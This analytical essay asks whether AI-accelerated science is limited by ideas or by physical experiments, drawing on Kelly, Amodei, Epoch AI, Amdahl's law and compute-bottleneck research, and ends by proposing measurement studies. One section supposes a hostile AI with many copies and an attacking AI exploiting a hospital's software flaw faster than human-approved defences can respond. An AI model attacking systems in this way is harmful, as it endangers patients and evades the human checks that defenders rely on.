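People have long disputed whether experiments or ideas hold science back. Kelly calls the belief that progress lacks only intelligence "thinkism". He argues that nobody could read about all the past experiments in nuclear physics and then produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Epoch AI, in *AI in 2030*, likewise expects that by 2030 anything physical in scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than anything digital. Predictions about superintelligence often include Dyson spheres, which are vast arrays of solar collectors around stars. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Ho (2026) urges people to think harder about what it would take to build one.

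Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the strongest case that better thinking could speed up science in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepts that cells and animals grow at their own pace and that clinical trials take time, but argues that a few discoveries account for much of the progress in biology and that people could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. For most of that time, the main thing missing was the idea. Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

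That forecast implies a tenfold gain, which by Amdahl's law is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up at most a tenth of the time the research would otherwise take. Kelly and Amodei could therefore agree that experiments are necessary and still disagree about how many a very good scientist would need.

AlphaFold partly supports each view. It lets biologists skip many experiments that would have taken months, as Amodei would expect. But it learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and a field without such a collection would have to build one first. Epoch AI adds that if digital research speeds up as predicted, people will have more money and strong incentives to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

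Research on AI itself is a special case because its experiments run on computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI developers to estimate whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of their model implied that they can, but a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best AI models implied that they cannot. It is therefore unclear from the available data whether a million automated researchers would greatly speed up AI development or spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

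### When both sides can buy the same computers

Cheap computing power gives an AI an advantage over people only if people have less of it. A hostile AI with 10,000 copies would make up one ten-thousandth of a population of 100 million agents, and people could use many of the others against it if those agents stayed loyal. If the price of a given level of performance falls thirteenfold each year, a defender who is one year behind can match the attacker's old performance for about 8 per cent of what the attacker paid, though this doesn't help if the attacker wins within the year.

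Amdahl's law may limit defenders more than attackers, because the side that waits for people gains less from faster machines, and defenders have good reasons to keep people involved. Suppose an attacking AI needs an hour to find a flaw in a hospital's software and another hour to use it. The hospital's own AI also finds the flaw and writes a repair within an hour, but the staff take two weeks to test and install it. Doubling the speed of both AIs cuts the attack from two hours to one, while the defence still takes about two weeks. The hospital could avoid the delay by letting its AI install repairs without approval, but it would lose a safeguard against that AI's mistakes.

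### How to find the bottleneck

To find out what limits a field, researchers could randomly divide similar laboratories into three groups and give one group ten times as much AI, another ten times as much equipment and technical staff, and the last both. If extra AI alone produced many more confirmed discoveries, a shortage of thinking had been holding the laboratories back. If extra AI helped only when combined with the extra equipment and staff, experiments had been the constraint.

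Laboratories and software firms could also help by recording how long each project spends on thinking, experiments, review and waiting for permission. As AI gets cheaper, the share of time spent thinking should shrink. If total project time shrinks too, Amdahl's limit is still far off. If total time stops falling, the records will show which step is causing the delay. The number of experiments per discovery matters just as much, because a fall would mean that better thinking was replacing physical work.

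Developers could give the same unsolved problems to teams of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, once with the same total number of tokens for each team and once with the same number for each agent. The first test would show whether dividing the work helps, and the second how quickly the returns to extra computing power fall. They should also count the hours people spend choosing the problems, directing the agents and checking the answers, since those hours may become the scarcest resource.
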